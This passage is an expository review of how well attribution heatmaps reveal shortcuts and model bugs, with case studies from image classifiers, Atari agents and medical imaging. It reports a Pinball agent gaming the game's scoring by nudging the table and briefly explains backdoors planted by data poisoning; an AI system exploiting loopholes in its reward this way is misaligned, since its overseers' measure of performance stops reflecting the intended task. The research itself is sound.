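# How well attribution methods detect spurious correlations and model bugs

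## What attribution methods show and what counts as finding a bug

An attribution method scores each input feature of a machine-learning model for its part in one prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. For images, software usually displays the scores over the picture as a heatmap. Developers and auditors often use these scores to check whether a model is right for the wrong reasons. For instance, a classifier may label X-rays correctly because it relies on a hospital's mark on the film, and then fail at another hospital. Studies disagree about how often attribution reveals such faults, partly because they use different criteria for finding one.

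### How the methods compute their scores

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally for a model F that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of "horse". An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of the features; for images it is often a black picture. The definition does not specify how to compute the contributions.

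The simplest answer is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each feature: how fast the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only thing that raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

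IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, equal to the full rise in the output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output. LRP distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and keeps the total the same from layer to layer. A positive score on a pixel is evidence for the class and a negative score is evidence against it. Grad-CAM works back only as far as a late convolutional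 layer of an image network. Each map in that layer records roughly where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights the maps by how strongly the class score responds to them, then sums them. The layer has far fewer cells than the image has pixels, so the heatmap is coarse and blurry.

The remaining two methods, LIME and SHAP, can work from the model's inputs and outputs alone. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which greys out random selections of an image's patches (or deletes words from a text), records the model's output each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, with most weight on the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing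 a payout among players. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Calculating exact values takes a lot of computation, so software approximates them.

Two methods can give different attributions without either containing a mistake. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it sets the minimum. The Shapley approach gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

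### The defects

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water, so the background correlates with the label, but this correlation is spurious because the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to classify the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The images alone don't determine which feature is spurious, so someone has to specify the task. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead requires that the spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* reasonably rejects that condition, since even a perfect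 correlation in a dataset can be spurious.

A shortcut is a spurious correlation in the data that a model has learned to rely on. A model does not always rely on the spurious correlations in its training data.

A model that scores well by using a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, and he reports in *Clever Hans* that when the horse tapped out numerals shown on cards, 98% of answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans gave 89% correct answers when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. His cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number.

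Target leakage occurs when an input contains information about the outcome that would not be available at prediction time. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which patient ID numbers correlated heavily with the class being predicted. They argue that this fault would be very hard to spot in the raw data but much easier to spot in a list of attribution scores, where the ID would appear near the top. That is plausible for a named column in a table, but they don't support it with an experiment.

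A backdoor is behaviour deliberately trained into a model and triggered by a chosen input pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, for example by adding a small sticker to some images and giving them all the same false label. Ordinary test images lack the sticker, so the model's test accuracy can look normal.

### A classifier with two features

An invented example shows how a correct attribution can still leave a shortcut out of sight. Suppose a classifier gives each photograph

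score = 1 × shape + 2 × tag

and outputs "horse" when the score is at least 1. Shape is 1 if the picture contains the outline of a horse and 0 otherwise. Tag is 1 if a photographer's name appears in the corner. For a linear model, a natural contribution is the weight times the value, and with a baseline of zeros both Integrated Gradients and LRP reduce to it here.

| Photograph | Score | Contribution of shape | Contribution of tag |
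|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Horse without tag | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first photograph, two thirds of the score comes from the tag. In the second, the tag contributes nothing, so the heatmap highlights only the horse, as it would for a sound model, even though the classifier's weight on the tag is still 2. An inspector who saw only untagged horses would approve a model that labels a tagged car "horse", because the car's score of 0 + 2 is above the threshold.

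The plain gradient does better in this toy case. It is 1 for shape and 2 for tag in both photographs, but only because the model is linear. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between linear and nonlinear models with iris flowers. Its linear classifier uses sepal width for every flower, while its nonlinear one uses a mix of sepal width and length that varies from flower to flower. In a deep network, the gradient at an untagged photograph describes the effect of small changes to that photograph, and it may not reveal what adding a whole tag would do.

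SHAP can give a feature a nonzero score even when it is absent from the input. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive a feature's contribution as weight × (value − average value). If the tag has a weight of 2 and appears in a fifth of the photographs, it contributes 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 when it is present and 2 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.4 when it is absent. A score of −0.4 in a table column labelled "tag" would be a useful hint, but on an image it would fall on an empty corner, and I doubt many viewers would guess why.

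### Four outcomes of an inspection

What the model does and what the attribution suggests can combine in four ways.

| | Attribution suggests the defect | Attribution does not suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the defect | Detection | Miss |
| Model does not rely on it | False alarm | Correct pass |

The untagged horse is a miss. A false alarm would occur if the heatmap highlighted the corner even though the classifier gave the tag a weight of 0. Weight times value cannot produce that false alarm, but methods for deep networks can. Suppressors are features unrelated to the label that a good model uses to cancel noise in another feature. It is less clear whether highlighting a suppressor is a false alarm, because the model does use it.

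Missed bugs and false alarms both matter, and false alarms matter more when defects are rarer. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and inspection flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. It then flags 8 faulty models and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged models are faulty.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure detection, misses and false alarms separately. They train one model on images with a planted signal, an artificial feature such as a hospital tag that appears with one class, and compare it with a normal model. For detection, they compare the faulty model's heatmap on tagged images with an ideal heatmap that has all its score on the tag. For misses, they give both models untagged images. If the heatmaps look alike, nothing in them would alert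 an inspector. For false alarms, they give both models tagged images. If the heatmaps look alike, the normal model also seems to rely on the tag. All three measures are similarities between heatmaps, so a value of 0.4 does not mean that inspectors would err 40% of the time.

### What a reliance test adds

A heatmap alone cannot show which of the four outcomes occurred. If it highlights the corner, the model may rely on the tag or the attribution method may have erred. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to separate the model's errors from the method's errors and from side effects of altering the data.

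A reliance test does not use an attribution method. The tester adds, removes or swaps the suspected feature and measures the change in the model's output. Removing the tag from the horse photograph above lowers the score from 3 to 1, and adding it to a photograph of a car raises the score from 0 to 2, which changes the label. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran both tests on a real classifier of horse photographs. Adebayo and colleagues use the addition test to calculate a rate called the spurious score. They take images that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the signal's class, add the signal, and measure the share that the model then assigns to that class. They classify a model as relying on the signal if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and signal.

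Pfungst's experiments were also reliance tests, and they show how such a test can go wrong. The first blinders he put on the horse were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Anyone who counted them as "not seen", as the horse's owner did, would conclude that Hans needed no visual cue. Blurring a tag without erasing it could mislead a tester in the same way.

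The opposite error is to attribute a drop in a network's output to the missing feature when the alteration itself caused it. Covering part of an image with a grey rectangle may lower the output because the network was not trained on images with grey rectangles. Pfungst could rule out the possibility that the large blinders themselves disturbed Hans, because the horse answered well in them whenever the questioner was in view. A comparable control for an image is to cover a patch of the same size somewhere else.

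### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Testing whether a model relies on a particular feature requires someone to suspect that feature first. Once they suspect the tag, they can cut it out and measure the effect without a heatmap. Attribution is therefore most useful when nobody yet knows what to look for, which is also the harder case.

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. If someone warns her about the tag, she is in the known-signal setting and can pick X-rays that carry it, compute the attribution for the class that goes with it, and check whether the tag is highlighted. Without a warning, she is in the unknown-signal setting and first has to come across a tagged X-ray. If 2% of the images carry the tag, a random sample of 20 contains none of them about two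 times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If 20% carry it, a sample of that size misses them about once in a hundred times. She then has to notice the highlighted patch and know enough about X-rays to judge it irrelevant.

Experimenters can accidentally turn the second setting into the first. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) concludes from the Hans affair that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. A researcher who plants a tag and then judges whether the heatmap "clearly" reveals it breaks this rule.

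Researchers disagree about how to measure whether a method has found a bug. The miss measure of Adebayo and colleagues compares a faulty model with a normal one, which an engineer in a hospital seldom has. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations of different types when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective in that case after all.

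### What each kind of study can show

A case report can show that attribution led someone to a real fault if a reliance test confirmed the fault and the report makes clear whether anyone already suspected it. Case reports can't give a success rate, because people rarely write up cases where a faulty model's heatmaps looked fine. Researchers can count misses and false alarms in experiments with planted defects, because they know what the model relies on, but a bold stripe or a printed tag may be easier to see than faults that arise naturally.

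Neither kind of study shows what people do with the scores. A user experiment tests this directly by giving participants a sound or faulty model, with or without attributions, and recording whether they judge it correctly. The results depend on who takes part and what they are told beforehand. Interviews and observational studies show whether working developers consult attributions when they debug and what they do next. These studies can reveal that a tool goes unused or that its users trust it too much, but they rarely check independently whether the faults people report were real.

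## Case reports from photographs and video games

The best-known shortcut found with attribution is a copyright notice, or source tag, in the corner of some horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. Researchers used this public set of 9,963 images for years to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues first reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015). Sebastian Lapuschkin (formerly Bach) and colleagues tested its effect further in 2019.

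### The source tag on the horse photographs

Both papers compare two classifiers. One uses Fisher vectors, a standard technique before deep networks became dominant. It measures the local pattern of light and dark at many points in an image, summarises how these patterns deviate from 256 typical ones, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other is a deep neural network, pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection and then adjusted to the PASCAL VOC classes.

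The Fisher vector classifier and the network performed about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the true horse images above all others. In hindsight, the similar scores were a clue, because the Fisher vector classifier trailed the network by more than 24 points on sheep and by 12 points on average over the 20 classes.

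The network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. On one horse image, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap had almost all its relevance in the bottom-left corner, where closer inspection showed a source tag. About a fifth of the horse images had one. Many of the others came from show-jumping events, and in those images the classifier relied on the hurdles.

LRP's conservation rule, which keeps the total relevance the same from the output f(x) down to the pixels p, is supposed to make a phrase like "almost all its relevance" meaningful:

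f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is the relevance of unit j in layer l + 1. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, the formula for sharing out the relevance is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The division inflates scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9, its two inputs get scores of 10 and −9, far larger than the amount they share. Bach and colleagues therefore add a constant ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the inputs get 10/2 = 5 and −9/2 = −4.5, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. For the Fisher vector heatmaps, they set ε to 100, which they acknowledge breaks the conservation rule, because the resulting heatmaps were best at identifying regions whose alteration lowered the classifier's output. The corner's share of the heatmap is therefore not an exact measure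 of its share of the score, and the case that the classifier relies on the corner rests on experiments with the images.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse image, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier found a horse in that picture only when the tag was present. These results are strong evidence that the classifier relies on the tag, but the published demonstrations use individual pictures, and the meadow may have contributed to the second result if grass is common behind horses. The tag also can't fully explain the classifier's performance on horses, since four-fifths of the horse images lack it.

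Nobody seems to have noticed the tag for almost a decade, although participants in the PASCAL VOC competitions had speculated about how much classifiers used an object's surroundings. Bach and colleagues set out to measure that. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the tag would probably still be unknown without methods such as LRP. That seems too strong, because the tag was on every fifth horse image, and anyone who browsed the horse class probably had one on the screen. The heatmap gave people a reason to look at the corner and to think that it mattered.

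For boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". To measure such dependence on background, Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance per pixel outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it. Boats and aeroplanes had particularly high ratios. Software can compute the ratio for a whole dataset without anyone viewing a heatmap, but the method needs hand-drawn boxes and can't show which background feature the classifier used, such as a tag or a hurdle.

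Lapuschkin and colleagues give two main reasons why the network did not rely on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier summarises eight areas of the image separately, which makes it easy to put weight on whatever recurs in one corner. The network had also learned from ImageNet what many animals look like, including zebras and sorrel horses. Because the classifiers differ in both design and training data, comparing them can't show how much each reason contributes.

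### The Pinball agent and other game players

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to a network that plays Atari's *Video Pinball* better than people do. The network receives the last four frames and predicts the long-term reward of each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and LRP distributes that prediction over the pixels.

At first, the heatmaps assign relevance mainly to the ball and a pipe at the top right of the table. The agent steers the ball through this pipe four times, which earns an extra ball. The relevance then moves to a pipe at the top left, through which the agent repeatedly sends the ball for points. It does all of this by nudging the table and never uses the flippers, which receive no relevance in the heatmaps. The game penalises excessive nudging as a "tilt", and the agent stays just within the limit, but a real machine would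 tilt after a few strong shoves.

The nudging exploits a game loophole, not a spurious correlation. It causes the ball to pass through the pipe and so raises the score, both in training and afterwards, whereas the tag in the horse photographs merely accompanied the animal. If the task is to score points in this program, the agent has learned something true about it. The problem is that the program's rules differ from how people expect pinball to work, and relying on nudging would hurt performance only if someone changed those rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues also classify the tag as a dataset artifact and the nudging as a loophole.

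They argue that heatmaps from a single game clearly show that the agent ignores the flippers, whereas an observer without them would have to watch many games. But counting the agent's button presses would also show directly that it doesn't use the flippers.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a real shortcut in *Pong*. Agents that easily beat the computer opponent could not return the ball once the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle. The importance maps had marked the ball and both paddles, which looks like sound play because a good player might watch the opponent in order to shoot past it. A viewer would have had no reason to suspect a shortcut, even though the maps highlighted the feature behind it.

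*HackAtari* (2024), a set of 50 variations on 16 Atari games, uses the term goal misgeneralization for shortcuts of this kind in game-playing agents. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used an expanded set of variations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* and found huge drops in performance when agents played simpler versions of the games they had trained on. They exposed the shortcuts by changing the games, which doesn't require a heatmap.

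Changing the game can also test what people infer from a heatmap. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball gets trapped above the wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw relevance on the tunnel grow during training and concluded that the agent had learned to aim for it. Gradient maps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, started from a similar heatmap and moved the bricks sideways. If the agent aimed at tunnels, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel to its new position with similar strength, but it did not. They used a different agent and other attribution methods, so their result does not refute the earlier interpretation, but it shows how such an interpretation could be wrong.

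In *Amidar*, a maze game, Atrey and colleagues noticed that the heatmap often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player's own figure. They changed the displayed number during play. Random numbers and repeated resets to zero reduced the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. The heatmap was therefore right that the agent depended on the score, which is a rather strange thing for it to depend on. But the heatmap highlighted the score about as strongly under every change, harmful or not, so it could not show what the agent used the number for.

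### Models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from labelled images. Developers now build many classifiers on top of foundation models, which first learn from unlabelled or captioned images. If a foundation model learns a shortcut, every classifier built on it can inherit that shortcut. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined several of these models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

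A foundation model for images turns a picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x). It produces no class score, so Kauffmann and colleagues explain the similarity of two pictures, Σₖ Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′), with an extension of LRP called BiLRP. BiLRP runs LRP on each number Φₖ for both pictures. For each pair of patches, one from each picture, it then multiplies the two patches' scores and adds up the products over k. The researchers draw the resulting pair scores as lines connecting the two pictures.

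The researchers first looked at PubMedCLIP, a medical version of the image-and-text model CLIP. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the lines mostly joined pieces of text printed on the films. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, on X-rays from two collections. It classified every image from one collection correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images (40%) from the other. That sample is small, and the collections differ in more than their printed text. The finding was not a complete surprise, since the researchers had modelled their dataset on an earlier study of shortcuts in COVID-19 detection. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account of the work by the Berlin institute BIFOLD, traces the reliance on text to CLIP itself.

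The evidence is better for CLIP and trucks. BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two images of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues inserted such a logo into all 400 test images of eight truck types, and the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. More than half of its errors on these images were other trucks mislabelled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text restored accuracy on the images with logos to 85.0%. Earlier work had reported the same signal in models trained with labels, so it was new only for this kind of model.

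In images of 16 kinds of fish, CLIP and two image-only models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people holding the fish. The researchers tested the classifiers on images containing people and reweighted those images so that a person's presence no longer predicted the species.

| Model | Change in conditions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo on every truck | 85.0% | 80.5% |
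| Trained with labels | Logo on every truck | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR | Only fish images with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Only fish images with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| CLIP | Only fish images with people | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| Trained with labels | Only fish images with people | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The fish results are harder to interpret than the truck results because the test images change. On images without people, the model trained with labels lost 4.3 points, slightly more than SimCLR. The models' errors are more informative than these losses. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins made mistakes, they predicted one of the six species that people most often hold in the photographs more than 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained with labels.

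Kauffmann and colleagues also studied anomaly detectors, which learn what products without defects look like and flag new images that differ too much. Their simple detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by its distance from the closest training images. The attribution divides the score among those images, then among the pixels that differ. To see whether coarse shapes or fine detail mattered, they added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets them assign part of the score to each frequency. Much of the irrelevant contribution came from high frequencies, which capture fine detail such as specks on a pill or the grain of wood.

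The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which removes this fine noise. The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all images before training brought the scores to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore. The attribution had revealed a weakness that the researchers could trigger and fix, though it is debatable whether this weakness is a shortcut. The noise had raised the anomaly scores of sound and defective products alike, so part of the loss may come from an alarm threshold set on noisier images.

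### How often such searches succeed

These cases show that attribution can lead people to a fault they weren't looking for, but most published readings of heatmaps have much weaker support than the horse tag. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers related to game-playing agents and found 46 claims based on heatmaps, in 11 of the papers. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and for one of them that evidence was more heatmaps. More broadly, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of research on explaining AI, found that one in three papers used only anecdotal evidence for evaluation.

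Researchers tend to publish their most striking examples, and the horse tag is still the standard one. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, which looks back over a decade of the field, presents it as the well-known case. Equally clear cases may be scarce, or this one may just be easy to explain. In Fraunhofer HHI's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-author of the horse and Pinball studies, calls it "quite conceivable" that as many as half of the AI systems then in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. The press release gives no count to support this, and studies of a few chosen models could not provide one.

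One recorded search failed. The researchers inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes of the same neural network that relied on horse and rider, but missed that it used image padding to recognise aeroplanes. They discovered this only when they ran an automated search.

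## Case reports from medical imaging

In the best-documented medical cases, researchers suspected a shortcut before they looked at any heatmap. Hospitals use different scanners, mark their films differently and see different patients, so a network that can identify where an image came from can often predict the diagnosis. Attribution usually pointed to a possible shortcut, such as a metal marker or the edge of the film, which the researchers then had to test.

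### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays also work in hospitals that supplied no training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

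A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on external images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so much of its success on the combined set had to come from the difference between the hospitals.

That difference was large, with 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. A model using only the hospital could rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative test image that it ranks correctly, with ties counting half. At these rates, the positive image comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH in about 73% of pairs, which the model ranks correctly. Both images come from the same hospital in about 25% of pairs, which are ties. The model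 gets the remaining 2% wrong, so its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to recognise the hospital. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps in the paper explain this network's predictions. On individual NIH images, they highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, although most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital. Zech and colleagues did not show that the pneumonia network used the token, though retellings often say it did. They report no test in which they removed the token and measured the change in the pneumonia prediction.

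The evidence about the pneumonia network comes from changing its training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
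| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on internal test data the more closely the hospital predicted the diagnosis, and it did worse on the Indiana data whenever pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. The pattern doesn't show which visual feature the network used to recognize the hospital.

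Zech and colleagues nearly missed another possible spurious cue. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images themselves. The emergency department's machines came from another manufacturer, and the hospital had stored their images with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia network could also have used this difference between the images to predict the disease.

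### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) distrusted these results because the groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

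DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, on 408 positive images from a public repository, gathered from publications and websites, and on negative images from NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives at least came from the same region, also failed to transfer. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

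By then the researchers knew that something was wrong, but not which features were responsible. Their heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the film, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Someone who saw only a few of the heatmaps that highlighted the lungs might have approved the model.

The researchers also used generative adversarial networks, which train one network to alter images and another to distinguish the altered images from real ones, until the alterations are convincing. The first network learned to make a negative X-ray resemble those in the positive collection, and vice versa. Each result is a counterfactual image, which shows how the same patient's X-ray might have looked with the other label. The networks changed how dense the lungs appeared, as a radiologist would expect, but they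 also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image.

This technique can reveal differences that heatmaps of a few patients would not, but the generative networks learn how the two collections differ whether or not the classifier uses those differences. DeGrave and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The alterations together were therefore enough to change the prediction, but any one of them could still have been irrelevant.

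To test a single feature, they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding the type of marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so pasting alone can't explain the result. Because the heatmaps had often highlighted the shoulders, they also moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, and the predicted odds rose. Few people would have thought to test shoulder position without a heatmap, so this is probably the study's best evidence that attribution added something to the external test.

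DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because an external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a COVID-19 model could use either and still pass an external test. The argument is reasonable, but they showed only that networks can detect these two features, not that their COVID-19 models relied on them. Their conclusion that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease is therefore partly an estimate.

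Later models had better training data. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations from UK hospitals and tested them on held-out images from Leeds. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, although many of the original papers had reported more than 0.90. On images from a Spanish hospital, the AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, but that dataset also used a different definition of a COVID-19 case.

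The highlighted regions depended on the attribution method. For correct positive predictions by the best model, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. Finer gradient-based maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and writing on the film. Even the heart borders may reflect a shortcut, because their appearance depends on the direction of the beam. Staff take X-rays from the front when a patient is too ill to stand in the usual position, and 83% of the positive training images were taken this way, compared with 65% of the negative ones. The model also produced more false positives on such images, which is consistent with a shortcut, though these patients differ in more than the direction of the beam.

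Harkness and colleagues then retrained the three best designs on images cropped to the area around the lungs, a common remedy for shortcuts at the edge of a film. The best model's AUC in Leeds fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. They suggest that the cropped models did slightly worse because they had lost shortcuts such as the annotations. If so, the annotations had contributed very little to performance, or the retrained network used other shortcuts in their place. Tubes and wires remained visible after cropping, and the new heatmaps highlighted them. The differences in accuracy between men and women also remained. Because the cropped models were trained anew, comparing them with the original network can't establish what the original relied on.

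### Ink and rulers on photographs of skin

Dermatologists often mark the skin next to a suspicious mole with violet ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 lesions before and after applying the ink.

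Of the 107 benign moles, the network wrongly classified 17 as melanoma without the ink and 58 with it. Specificity, the share of benign lesions that a test correctly clears, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. This is one of the cleanest tests in the field of whether a model relies on a spurious feature, because the researchers marked the skin itself rather than editing the photographs. Gradient heatmaps also linked the ink to the extra false positives, but the paired photographs had already shown that the ink caused them.

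Winkler and colleagues also cropped the marked photographs to the lesion, and the number of false positives fell to 3. This was far fewer than before they applied the ink, so cropping did more than remove the ink. Cutting out other distracting skin or making the lesion larger in the frame may also have helped. Comparing only the marked and cropped photographs would therefore overestimate the effect of the ink.

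The researchers think that melanomas may have had ink on them more often than benign moles did in the more than 120,000 training images. That would make the ink an ordinary spurious correlation, but this remains a conjecture.

Scale bars cause similar problems. In a separate study, Winkler and colleagues superimposed them on photographs of skin lesions. Four of the bars reduced the network's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, according to the abstract in Physician's Weekly. A specificity of 0% means the network classified every benign lesion as a melanoma. The effect varied so much between bars that testing only one could have badly understated the problem.

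### Chest drains and pacemakers

A highlighted medical device is harder to notice than highlighted ink beside a lesion, because the device often lies in the part of the body that a sound model should examine. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors may insert a drain to let it out. Many positive images in the NIH dataset show patients who already have a drain. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network could learn to detect the drain and then miss the condition in untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

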